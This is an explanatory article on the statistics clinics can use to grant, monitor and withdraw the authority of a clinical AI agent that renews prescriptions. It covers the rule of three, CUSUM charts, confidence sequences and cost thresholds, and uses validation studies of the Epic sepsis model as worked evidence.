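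If none of n cases has a serious event, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With no serious event in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The limit falls to 1.2 percent after 250 such cases and 0.6 percent after 500. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, a clinic would need about 3,000 cases without a serious event.

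The same formula gives the chance that a dangerous agent looks safe. An agent that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of handling 500 cases without seriously harming anyone (0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61). The chance is 29 percent for 1,250 cases, the total that Doctronic's signed agreement requires physicians to review in full.

A single serious event is also hard to interpret. An agent that harms one patient in 10,000 on average still has about a 5 percent chance of harming at least one of its first 500 patients (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Such an event is a good reason to pause the agent and find out what happened, but it doesn't by itself prove that the agent is worse than the clinic had believed.

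The rule is optimistic in practice because it assumes that cases are independent and that someone would have noticed any harm. Three renewals of the same tablets for one patient are not three independent tests. The rule also applies only to the patients in the sample. If 25 of 250 clean renewals were for people over 80, the upper limit for that age group is about 11 percent.

### How easily an agent passes an agreement test

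Disagreements between physicians and an agent are much more common than serious harm, so a small sample provides more information about them. Suppose the clinic reviews 100 renewals and requires at least 95 agreements, so an agent passes with at most 5 disagreements. If the agent's true agreement rate is a, the chance of exactly k disagreements is C(100, k) × (1 − a)ᵏ × a¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases are disagreements. An agent with a true rate of 90 percent has a roughly 6 percent chance of passing, which is the sum of 0.6, 1.6 and 3.4 percent for k = 3, 4 and 5 and about 0.2 percent for the three smaller values combined.

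The table repeats the calculation for other agents and for a stricter test, similar to Legion's, that allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 cases.

| True agreement rate | Passes with at least 95 of 100 | Passes with at most 4 disagreements in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Almost never |
| 95% | 62% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 92% | 13% |
| 98% | 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 89% |

The first test keeps out most agents at 90 percent, but it can't reliably distinguish an agent at 95 percent from one at 97 percent. A result of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 89 to 98 percent. The second test is so strict that an agent at 98 percent fails more often than it passes. A company could reasonably complain about that, although the state might reply that it wants agents well above the threshold.

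Raising the bar keeps out more bad agents but also more good ones. Reviewing more cases makes bad agents less likely to pass and good agents more likely to pass. With 400 cases and the same 95 percent bar, an agent at 90 percent passes less than 0.1 percent of the time, and an agent at 97 percent passes about 99 percent of the time.

Repeated attempts undo much of this protection. If a company can retake the 100-case test with fresh cases whenever it fails, an agent at 90 percent has a 16 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.942³) and a 45 percent chance in ten. An advancement criterion should specify how many times a company may try, or count the failed attempts in the total.

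### What a spot check can find

Once the clinic moves to spot checks, it gathers evidence about rare errors much more slowly. If an error occurs once in 1,000 renewals and physicians check a random 10 percent, they see it on average once in 10,000 renewals (0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001). Over 10,000 renewals, about ten patients would have had the error, and there is a 37 percent chance that the physicians would have seen none of these cases (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the clinic needs about 30,000 renewals (3/0.0001), which would contain about 30 errors.

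Checking a sample is still far better than checking nothing. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses British proposals to let software report normal films by itself, and points out that the usual discrepancy audits disappear when radiologists stop reading those films. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI has called normal, and says that adverse event reports are likely to be too few to rely on. For the renewal agent, the clinic could also take a larger sample of renewals for the riskier drugs, as long as it analysed that sample separately from the random one.

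Factories have long used a rule that adjusts how much they inspect based on the results. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row have no defects, then checks only a fraction. After one defect, the inspector goes back to checking every unit. For renewals, the clinic might check every case until 250 in a row are correct, then check 10 percent.

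If the error rate is p and q = 1 − p, the average number of cases needed to reach a run of 250 correct ones is (1 − q²⁵⁰)/(p × q²⁵⁰). With an error in 1 percent of cases, that is about 1,130 cases. The spot checks that follow continue for an average of 1/(0.10 × 0.01) = 1,000 cases before a physician finds an error, so physicians check about 58 percent of all renewals in the long run. With an error in 0.1 percent of cases, the run takes about 280 cases, the spot checks continue for an average of 10,000, and physicians check 12 percent of renewals. The clinic doesn't need to estimate the error rate to apply the rule. But the first detected error, however trivial, sends even a good agent back to full checking, so the rule works best if the clinic counts only serious errors.

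### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If a clinic instead tested every week whether the agent's error rate had gone above 5 percent, using an ordinary significance test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, each new test would increase the overall chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates this overall chance when researchers keep testing accumulating data at the 5 percent level. It is 8 percent after two tests, 14 percent after five, 25 percent after 20, and 32 percent after 50. A clinic that tested weekly would thus have roughly a one in three chance of a false alarm within a year, and if it kept testing indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain.

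The figures would be even higher if each look used new data. Twenty separate tests would give at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A coordinating program that changes an agent's weight after every case has the same problem.

### A worked cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct case. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, gives the amount added for each yes-or-no result as the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability under the bad error rate the clinic wants to detect and its probability under the acceptable rate.

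Suppose the clinic accepts disagreements, most of them minor, in 5 percent of renewals and wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 10 percent. Then:

- an error adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693
- a correct case subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054
- the score never goes below zero, and the clinic acts when it reaches 3

About 13 correct cases cancel one error. The table follows a bad run from a score of zero.

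| Case in which the agent errs | Correct cases since the previous error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.693 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.062 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.593 |
| 20 | 7 | 1.908 |
| 26 | 5 | 2.331 |
| 31 | 4 | 2.808 |
| 38 | 6 | 3.177 |

The chart raises an alarm at case 38, after seven errors. A typical alarm would take longer if the true error rate had doubled from 5 to 10 percent. The score would then rise by an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.021 per case, which suggests about 145 cases to climb from 0 to 3. The climb is shorter because the score cannot fall below zero, and a standard approximation puts the average nearer 110 cases. By the same approximation, an agent whose error rate stayed at 5 percent would set off a false alarm about once in 1,300 cases. Raising the alarm threshold from 3 to 4 roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds about 50 cases to the time needed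 to detect a doubled error rate.

All these figures are counts of reviewed cases. If physicians check only 10 percent of renewals, it takes 1,100 patients to produce 110 reviewed cases, and about 110 of those patients will have had a faulty renewal. A trigger that worked well under retrospective review can therefore become slow when the clinic moves to spot checks, even if the threshold stays the same.

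The floor keeps a good record from masking later errors. Without it, the score would be about −32 after 600 correct cases in a row, and the agent would have to make some 50 errors to bring it up to 3. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this building up credit. They compared the CUSUM with a display popular among surgeons that adds up expected minus observed deaths. In simulations with an expected death rate of 10 percent and six deaths in a row just before patient 100, the CUSUM was above its limit at patient 100 every time, while the other display was beyond its limit only 32 percent of the time.

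The CUSUM was slower to detect a problem when events were rare. When the death rate was 2 percent from the start instead of the expected 1 percent, only 32 percent of the simulated charts were above the limit at patient 200. A chart of serious harms from blood-pressure renewals would be slower still, since such harms are presumably much rarer than deaths in surgery.

### Adjusting for risk

A plain CUSUM doesn't adjust for how difficult each patient's case is. If the clinic begins to admit patients with kidney disease, the agent may make more errors because their cases are harder, and the chart would raise an alarm even if the agent handled them as well as anyone could. Surgeons have the same problem when they take on sicker patients. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* illustrates this with a British cardiac centre that performed 6,994 operations between 1992 and 1998.

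Steiner and Woodall's chart adjusts each score by the patient's expected risk p. To detect a doubling in the odds of an error, an error scores ln[2/(1 + p)] and a correct decision scores ln[1/(1 + p)]. For a simple renewal with an expected error rate of 2 percent, an error adds 0.67 and a correct decision subtracts 0.02. For a difficult one with an expected rate of 20 percent, an error adds 0.51 and a correct decision subtracts 0.18. The agent thus gets more credit for deciding a hard case correctly and more blame for an error on an easy one. Someone has to estimate the risks beforehand, and an estimate that is too high for older patients could hide the agent's poor performance with them.

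In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried such charts on two commercial chest X-ray tools, using 898 old films from one British hospital trust. For each finding, they estimated how often the tool should report it, given the patient's age and sex, and watched for a doubling or halving of the odds. They ran 5,000 simulations per finding to choose a limit with about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Most findings were stable, but one tool began to report one kind of lung shadowing more often than expected and two aortic findings less often, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest.

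These charts tracked what the tools reported, without checking whether the reports were right, and weren't corrected for the number of charts. A clinic that runs 40 independent charts, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed, so four signals may be weaker evidence of a change than they seem. A CUSUM alarm is a reason to investigate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that a hospital look for the root cause, such as a new treatment guideline or a change in the patients, before it decides whether to correct the algorithm.

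### Confidence sequences

A CUSUM is good at detecting a change of a chosen size, but it doesn't estimate the agent's current error rate. A confidence sequence estimates that rate with a series of intervals, updated after every case. All the intervals contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines this guarantee, which an ordinary 95 percent interval gives only for one sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee still holds if the clinic checks the interval after each renewal and stops at any time.

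*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of AI models, gives a simple formula for the interval. After n cases, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus √[ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)], where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) and δ is 0.05 for a 95 percent guarantee. The formula divides that 5 percent among all possible looks, with a smaller share for each later one. The shares add up to exactly δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

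Allowing repeated looks at the results widens the margin. It is about 17 percentage points after 250 cases, 9.5 after 1,000 and 7 after 2,000, whereas an ordinary interval for an agent with 95 percent agreement in 1,000 cases has a margin of only 1.4 points. If the clinic wanted to be sure that the true agreement rate was above 90 percent, an agent that physicians agreed with 97 percent of the time would need about 2,000 cases under the simple formula. More refined formulas need fewer cases, but their intervals are still wider than one for a single planned look. The ordinary calculation is fine for a one-off decision after exactly 250 cases, but the sequence is more useful when the company wants to apply as soon as the results look good.

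Confidence sequences can also serve as withdrawal triggers. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses them to raise an alarm when a change in the data makes a model's errors significantly worse, and to ignore harmless changes. A shift towards younger patients, for example, might alter the renewal agent's inputs substantially without affecting its decisions.

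An average over the agent's whole history responds slowly to a recent change. If the agent has a 5 percent error rate for 5,000 cases and then 10 percent for 500, its overall rate rises only to about 5.5 percent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) adapts confidence sequences to detect such changes, and the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

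Few hospitals are likely to have any of this in place. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It proposes, for predictive models only, that each hospital state beforehand how large a fall in performance it will tolerate and then test whether the fall exceeds that amount. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody has applied methods such as confidence sequences to judging whether there is enough evidence for a governance decision. These methods are mathematically sound, but their value for setting the authority of clinical agents is untested.

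### Weighing errors against review and delay

No statistical method can say which error rate is acceptable. That depends on what an error costs compared with preventing it. Let e be the rate of harmful errors, k the share that a reviewer catches, H the cost of a harmful error, r the cost of a review, and d the cost to the patient of waiting for it. Advance review is worth its cost when:

e × k × H > r + d

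Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes $5 of a physician's time, the wait costs the patient $1, reviewers catch 75 percent of harmful errors, and such an error costs $2,000 on average. The break-even rate of harmful errors is then 6/(0.75 × 2,000) = 0.4 percent. The clinic should keep advance review above that rate, because below it the reviews cost more than they save. For a blood thinner, where a harmful error might cost $50,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.016 percent. People who dislike putting a price on harm can instead ask how many reviews they would do to prevent one harmful error. At these two break-even rates, it takes about 333 and 8,333 reviews, respectively.

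By the rule of three, the clinic needs 3/0.004 = 750 cases without a harmful error to show with 95 percent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 0.4 percent of cases. For the blood thinner, it needs almost 19,000. A single requirement of 250 cases for every drug would therefore be too low for both drugs in this example, and far too low for the blood thinner.

A clinic that wanted only to minimize expected cost would need fewer cases. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its best estimate after 250 clean cases is 1/252, or 0.4 percent, which is already the break-even rate. The other 500 cases protect against the possibility that the agent is worse than that estimate. Whether this protection is worth the extra cases depends partly on who bears the risk, because a patient who has a bleed can't average out the harm the way a company with thousands of customers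 can average its losses.

Review also produces evidence for the next decision, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Retrospective review keeps this benefit without making patients wait, but it catches errors later. The clinic may also be able to learn more from each review. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes methods that combine a few clinician-checked cases with many AI predictions to get narrower intervals than the checked cases alone would give.

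The cost of delay, d, can be much more than $1. If a patient has no doctor and would otherwise run out of tablets, d may exceed everything else in the formula, which raises the break-even error rate. This arithmetic underlies PHTI's suggestion that poorer health systems might accept weaker evidence.

### Should authority be harder to gain than to lose?

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an asymmetric rule for AI agents in general. An agent gains authority over a skill only if its measured results are good enough and a person authorises the change. It loses authority automatically when people have to correct its outputs too often or when the cases become too unfamiliar. To regain authority, it must pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation.

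Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, would promote an agent only if the share of its outputs needing correction is low and also lower than it was three periods earlier. An agent that never needed a correction would therefore never advance, because its share could not fall below zero. They did not test the promotion rule. In their small pilot, one language model scored another's answers to 40 to 60 prompts.

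Industrial inspection has a similar asymmetry. In SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ANSI/ASQ Z1.9)*, a supplier under normal inspection needs ten accepted batches in a row to earn reduced inspection but loses it after one failed batch.

Two considerations support such rules, which use different rates for raising and lowering an agent's authority. After promotion, the clinic sees fewer cases and sees them later, so it has to act on weaker evidence to act in time. A false alarm also often costs little. If it leads to 250 unnecessary advance reviews at $6 each, it costs $1,500, less than one harmful error in the example. The usual argument for such rules is that a harmful error costs more than an unnecessary review. The cost formula already includes that difference, which is why the break-even rate is low, but the difference doesn't justify using two rates.

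However, frequent false alarms can remove much of the benefit of granting authority. With the CUSUM above, an agent whose performance never changed would set off an alarm about every 1,300 reviewed cases. If physicians normally reviewed every case after the fact, and each alarm led to 250 cases of advance review, the agent would needlessly be under advance review for 250 of every 1,550 cases, or 16 percent. If it needed 1,000 cases to return, the share would be 43 percent. Staff would also have to be available for advance review at short notice, and a clinic that had given its reviewers other jobs might start ignoring alarms.

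Economic theory gives some support for being less strict at the start. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a regulator that can test an activity before approval, keep learning after it, and withdraw approval if enough bad news arrives. It concludes that authorisation, where regulators use it, should be lenient. This could appeal to a clinic, because waiting for proof delays a useful service.

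Neither model is about clinical agents, and the case for granting authority on little evidence depends on being able to withdraw it quickly. For lisinopril at an unchanged dose, where most mistakes are correctable and physicians still check every case the next morning, a modest threshold for promotion and a sensitive trigger for withdrawal seem right. For a blood thinner with only 10 percent of cases spot-checked, the clinic would learn of a problem too late for withdrawal to help the first patients, so most of the evidence has to come before promotion.

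The size of the response can also vary. A serious event, such as a renewal during pregnancy, justifies an immediate pause. A CUSUM alarm about minor disagreements might only move the agent from spot checks to retrospective review. That change does little harm if the alarm is false, and it quickly produces the cases needed to find out whether it is.

### How an agent can regain authority

A clinic that switches the agent off gets no new evidence, so any later decision to restore authority would depend on the old record or the company's assurances. Running the agent silently instead lets the clinic build a new record without affecting patients.

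*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital ran its AI on live cases before first deploying it, with the output hidden from everyone involved in care. The hospital used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety case. The same method would suit an agent that has lost its authority, particularly because physicians are already making the decisions against which its output would be compared.

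Suppose the renewal agent misread one laboratory's units and the company has corrected the fault. The clinic could first rerun the cases that went wrong. This checks the repair but does not test for new faults, so the clinic should then run the agent silently on fresh requests. At 40 requests a day, the 750 clean cases from the earlier example would take 19 working days. If the standard were 3,000 cases, one clinic would need 75 working days, but 2,000 clinics would need less than one day if all of them ran the corrected version silently and had enough people to score the results.

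Better results after a withdrawal don't necessarily mean that the repair worked. In the CUSUM example, the agent made seven errors in 38 cases, a rate of 18 percent. If its true rate had been 5 percent all along, the alarm was bad luck, and the next 100 cases would probably contain about five errors even if the company had changed nothing. The clinic therefore needs to find a cause for the errors as well as see an improvement. If a careful investigation finds no cause, the clinic can reasonably count the earlier good record, reset the chart to zero and restore authority sooner. If the company has replaced the underlying model, the earlier record largely describes a different agent.

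*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can't directly establish savings in clinicians' workload or reporting time. Silent running also doesn't show patients' outcomes under the agent. A cautious clinic would therefore restore authority in steps, starting with silent running, then moving to a short period of advance review, and then to retrospective review.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after deployment, found that silent trials vary widely and have no agreed standard. It also found little direct evidence of how organisations retire models in practice. A clinic that withdraws an agent's authority will therefore probably have to write its own rules for restoring it, preferably before the first alarm.

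## What monitoring of deployed clinical AI can measure

A monitoring chart is only useful if someone can determine which of the agent's decisions were wrong, and in a working hospital this can be harder than the statistical analysis. The patient's outcome may not be known until a year later, or ever, or a clinician may have changed it by acting on the software's advice. Most of the published evidence concerns prediction models, because hospitals have used them for much longer than agents.

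### Algorithmovigilance

In pharmacovigilance, companies and regulators monitor a medicine after it goes on sale, when a larger and more varied group of patients takes it than in the trials. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Peter Embí proposed doing the same for health algorithms in 2021 and called it "algorithmovigilance". In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, a 2024 talk to a federal advisory committee, Embí defined it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare.

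Clinical AI is only partly comparable to drugs, because software can change overnight while a tablet's ingredients stay the same. Its failures can also be harder to notice. A patient who develops a rash after starting a new drug may well report it, but if a warning system begins to miss a few more sick patients each month, nothing happens that looks like a side effect. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls this "silent failure" and says that reports of individual incidents are poorly suited to detecting it.

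*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It covers system integrity (whether the software and its data feeds are working), performance (whether the output stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). Problems in each area justify different decisions about an agent's authority. If the renewal agent's laboratory feed breaks, the clinic can stop the agent within minutes without debating error rates. A rise in wrong renewals is a reason to narrow its authority. If the agent is accurate but neither saves time nor improves patients' health, the clinic has little reason to keep using it.

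Each Stanford monitoring plan also specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person must do. Without a named person and a planned action, a clinic can watch an agent's performance decline for months without responding.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert.

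*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7 percent. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, so it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

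At the alert setting studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 percent of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 33 percent, and about 12 percent of its flags were correct. Only 183 of those 843 cases involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the doctors were not already treating in time.

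Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and set their onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two groups disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

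Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the original's 7 to 14 percent. The study wasn't designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

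This is a real improvement, and it could justify showing the alert to a nurse who then examines the patient. It would be a poor basis for letting an agent start antibiotics by itself, because even at the best site 74 of every 100 flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. The share of alerts that are correct drops from 14.5 percent to about 4 percent, which means roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Scoring by stay shows whether the model identifies the right patients, while scoring by prediction is closer to what a nurse deals with during a shift. If an advancement criterion doesn't specify the unit,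 the company can choose whichever one gives the better result.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A model at UC Davis Health in California predicts which patients will need emergency care or an unplanned hospital admission in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* compares predictions based on patient data collected up to October 2021 with outcomes from the following year, so the scoring could not have been finished before October 2022.

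If a clinic judges its renewal agent by patients' blood pressure after six months, an agent handling 40 renewals a working day will have issued about 5,000 before the clinic knows how the first patients did. A stroke might happen years later, and if the patient has moved to another state, the clinic may never hear of it. UC Davis supplemented its own records with insurance claims, which can show visits to other hospitals, but a small clinic may not have access to claims.

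The usual remedy is to find an earlier substitute for the outcome. The clinic could have two physicians independently review a random 20 renewals a week and decide whether each was sound. At ten minutes per case each, this takes almost seven hours of physician time a week. Even if they found no errors in the 240 cases reviewed over 12 weeks, by the rule of three the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.25 percent. The physicians would also be judging whether each decision was reasonable, not whether the patient did well.

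The clinic can detect changes in the agent's inputs without waiting for outcomes. Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately for a change in the data and for a decline in performance. If the average age of patients who request renewals jumps by ten years, the clinic can see this within days. The jump would justify reviewing more cases, but by itself it would be weak grounds for withdrawing the agent's authority.

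### Correct alerts that prevent the outcome

Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Staff respond quickly and prevent half of those cases. The hospital then records sepsis in 150 of the flagged patients, so the model's flags appear to be right 15 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. If staff get better and prevent two-thirds of the cases, the apparent figure falls to 10 percent. A rule that withdraws the model when this figure drops too low could therefore switch it off when its flags are helping staff prevent the most cases.

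The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 100 of the 1,000 alerts, about 30 percent of those patients should develop sepsis, compared with 15 percent of the patients whose alerts staff saw. The 30 percent rate measures the model's accuracy, and the difference between the two rates measures the benefit of the alert. But withholding the alerts also causes about 15 extra cases of sepsis, and with only 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 40 percent.

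A hospital could defend withholding alerts only if it didn't know whether they helped. That uncertainty is reasonable for sepsis, because nobody has shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve outcomes, as Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, citing an earlier randomised evaluation. A more cautious hospital might withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then not learn whether alerts help the highest-risk patients.

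Randomisation is much easier to justify when deciding whether to remove a human check. A clinic whose renewal agent is under retrospective review could send a random 10 percent of cases to advance review and compare the share of patients in each group who received a harmful prescription. The randomly chosen patients get more protection than the others, so the drawbacks are mostly the extra physician time and some delay.

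Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so that a patient who would otherwise not have been counted is recorded as a correct prediction. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but point out that sepsis rates at the four sites stayed in line with earlier years and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the original model. Still, the new version was triggering the alerts while the original ran silently, so any inflation would probably have favoured the new one. Running both silently would have been a fairer test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

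### Cases that nobody follows up

The same definition of sepsis leaves out patients who never received treatment, so a case that both the model and the doctors miss counts as a correct negative. A hospital could look for such cases by asking physicians to read the charts of a random sample of patients whom the model didn't flag and nobody treated. This is slow when missed cases are rare. If 5 in every 1,000 of these patients had sepsis, a sample of 200 charts would contain one case on average.

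On Epic's advice, the sepsis study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the new version can't score them reliably. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. Catching 60 percent of the rest amounts to about 42 percent of all the hospital's sepsis cases, a much less impressive figure for anyone deciding how far to rely on the software.

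Monitoring the renewal agent through blood tests presents a similar difficulty. Suppose the agent renews lisinopril for 1,000 patients and the clinic wants to know how many develop high potassium, a known risk of the drug. 400 patients come back for a test, and 8 of them, or 2 percent of those tested, have a high result. The rate among the other 600 could differ, since they may have skipped the test because they felt well or because they couldn't get time off work.

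The clinic can choose 100 of the 600 at random, phone them and arrange tests. If 5 have high potassium, about 30 of the 600 probably do, which brings the total to 38 in 1,000, or 3.8 percent. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1.8 to 7.6 percent. At $50 for each call and test, the clinic would spend $5,000, and some patients will refuse. This is probably worth the money if the clinic is about to let the agent renew without advance review, because the rate from the 400 convenient results could be off by a factor of two or more.

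### Averages that conceal a local failure

Suppose 20 clinics each use the agent for 500 renewals a month, and the agent makes errors in 2 percent of them. One clinic's laboratory then changes how it reports kidney tests, and the error rate there rises to 10 percent. That clinic now has 50 errors a month instead of 10, but the total across all 10,000 renewals rises only from 200 to 240, or 2.4 percent. If the company withdraws the agent's authority only when the overall error rate reaches 3 percent, the agent keeps its authority at every clinic, including the one where the error rate is 10 percent.

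Some version of this is likely in any large deployment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can remain accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, patient group or generation of equipment. The second Epic model performed quite differently at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
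| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of the sepsis cases. The differences between sites probably have several causes. The model did better at sites where more cases began before or soon after arrival, and worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, whose patients are more complicated. Good results at MetroHealth would therefore be weak evidence for giving more authority at Michigan to an agent that relied on this model.

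The remedy is to report results separately for each site and patient group. The four health systems did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that the model's performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major deviation that suggested bias. UC Davis compared predicted and actual hospital use by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation.

Figures for small groups are very uncertain, however. MetroHealth recorded 30 encounters with sepsis among Asian patients in about a year. If the model had caught 18 of them, its sensitivity for that group would have been 60 percent, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 41 to 77 percent. The hospital could combine several years of data, but the software may have changed during that time. It could also pool results with similar hospitals, but that brings back some of the averaging.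 For very small groups, it may be sensible to keep clinician review in place longer and accept that the agent will take years to qualify to work independently with those patients. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks rarely set operational standards for reporting by subgroup, so a hospital has to choose its own groups and minimum sample sizes.

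### Drift, updates and inherited records

Drift comes from changes around the software, while an update changes the software itself, so a hospital should treat the agent's earlier record differently in each case.

The early months of COVID-19 are a clear example of drift. In the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to 21 percent three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so some or all of the extra alerts may have been correct.

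Performance also varies without any lasting decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose area under the curve stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. A hospital that compared only the best period with the worst could have mistaken this variation for serious deterioration. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some decline over time in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

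After drift, the old record still describes the same agent and shows what it can do with patients like the earlier ones, but an update replaces that agent with a new one under the same name. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test from before the original deployment whenever developers refine a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* is more flexible and asks for an assessment of each change, with revalidation where the change warrants it. Refusing all updates isn't safe either. Feng and colleagues point out that a "locked" model's performance can decay as the hospital around it changes.

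An easy way to test how much of the old version's record applies to the new version is to run both on the same past cases. Suppose physicians have agreed on the correct decision for 1,000 requests, and the old renewal agent got 20 of them wrong. The new version makes the same decision as the old one in 960 cases. In the other 40, one version renewed and the other referred the patient to a physician. The old version was wrong in 12 of these and right in 28, so the new version corrects 12 errors and adds 28, for a total of 36. Its error rate is 3.6 percent instead of 2 percent, even though the two versions agree in 96 percent of cases. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 28 would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

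The clinic should not carry over the old version's authority to this new one. If the replay had shown no new serious errors, the clinic could reasonably have kept the agent's authority and added a few weeks of retrospective review. In either case, the parts of the old record that concern the clinic's staff remain useful, such as evidence that pharmacists notice bad renewals and that physicians respond promptly to escalations.

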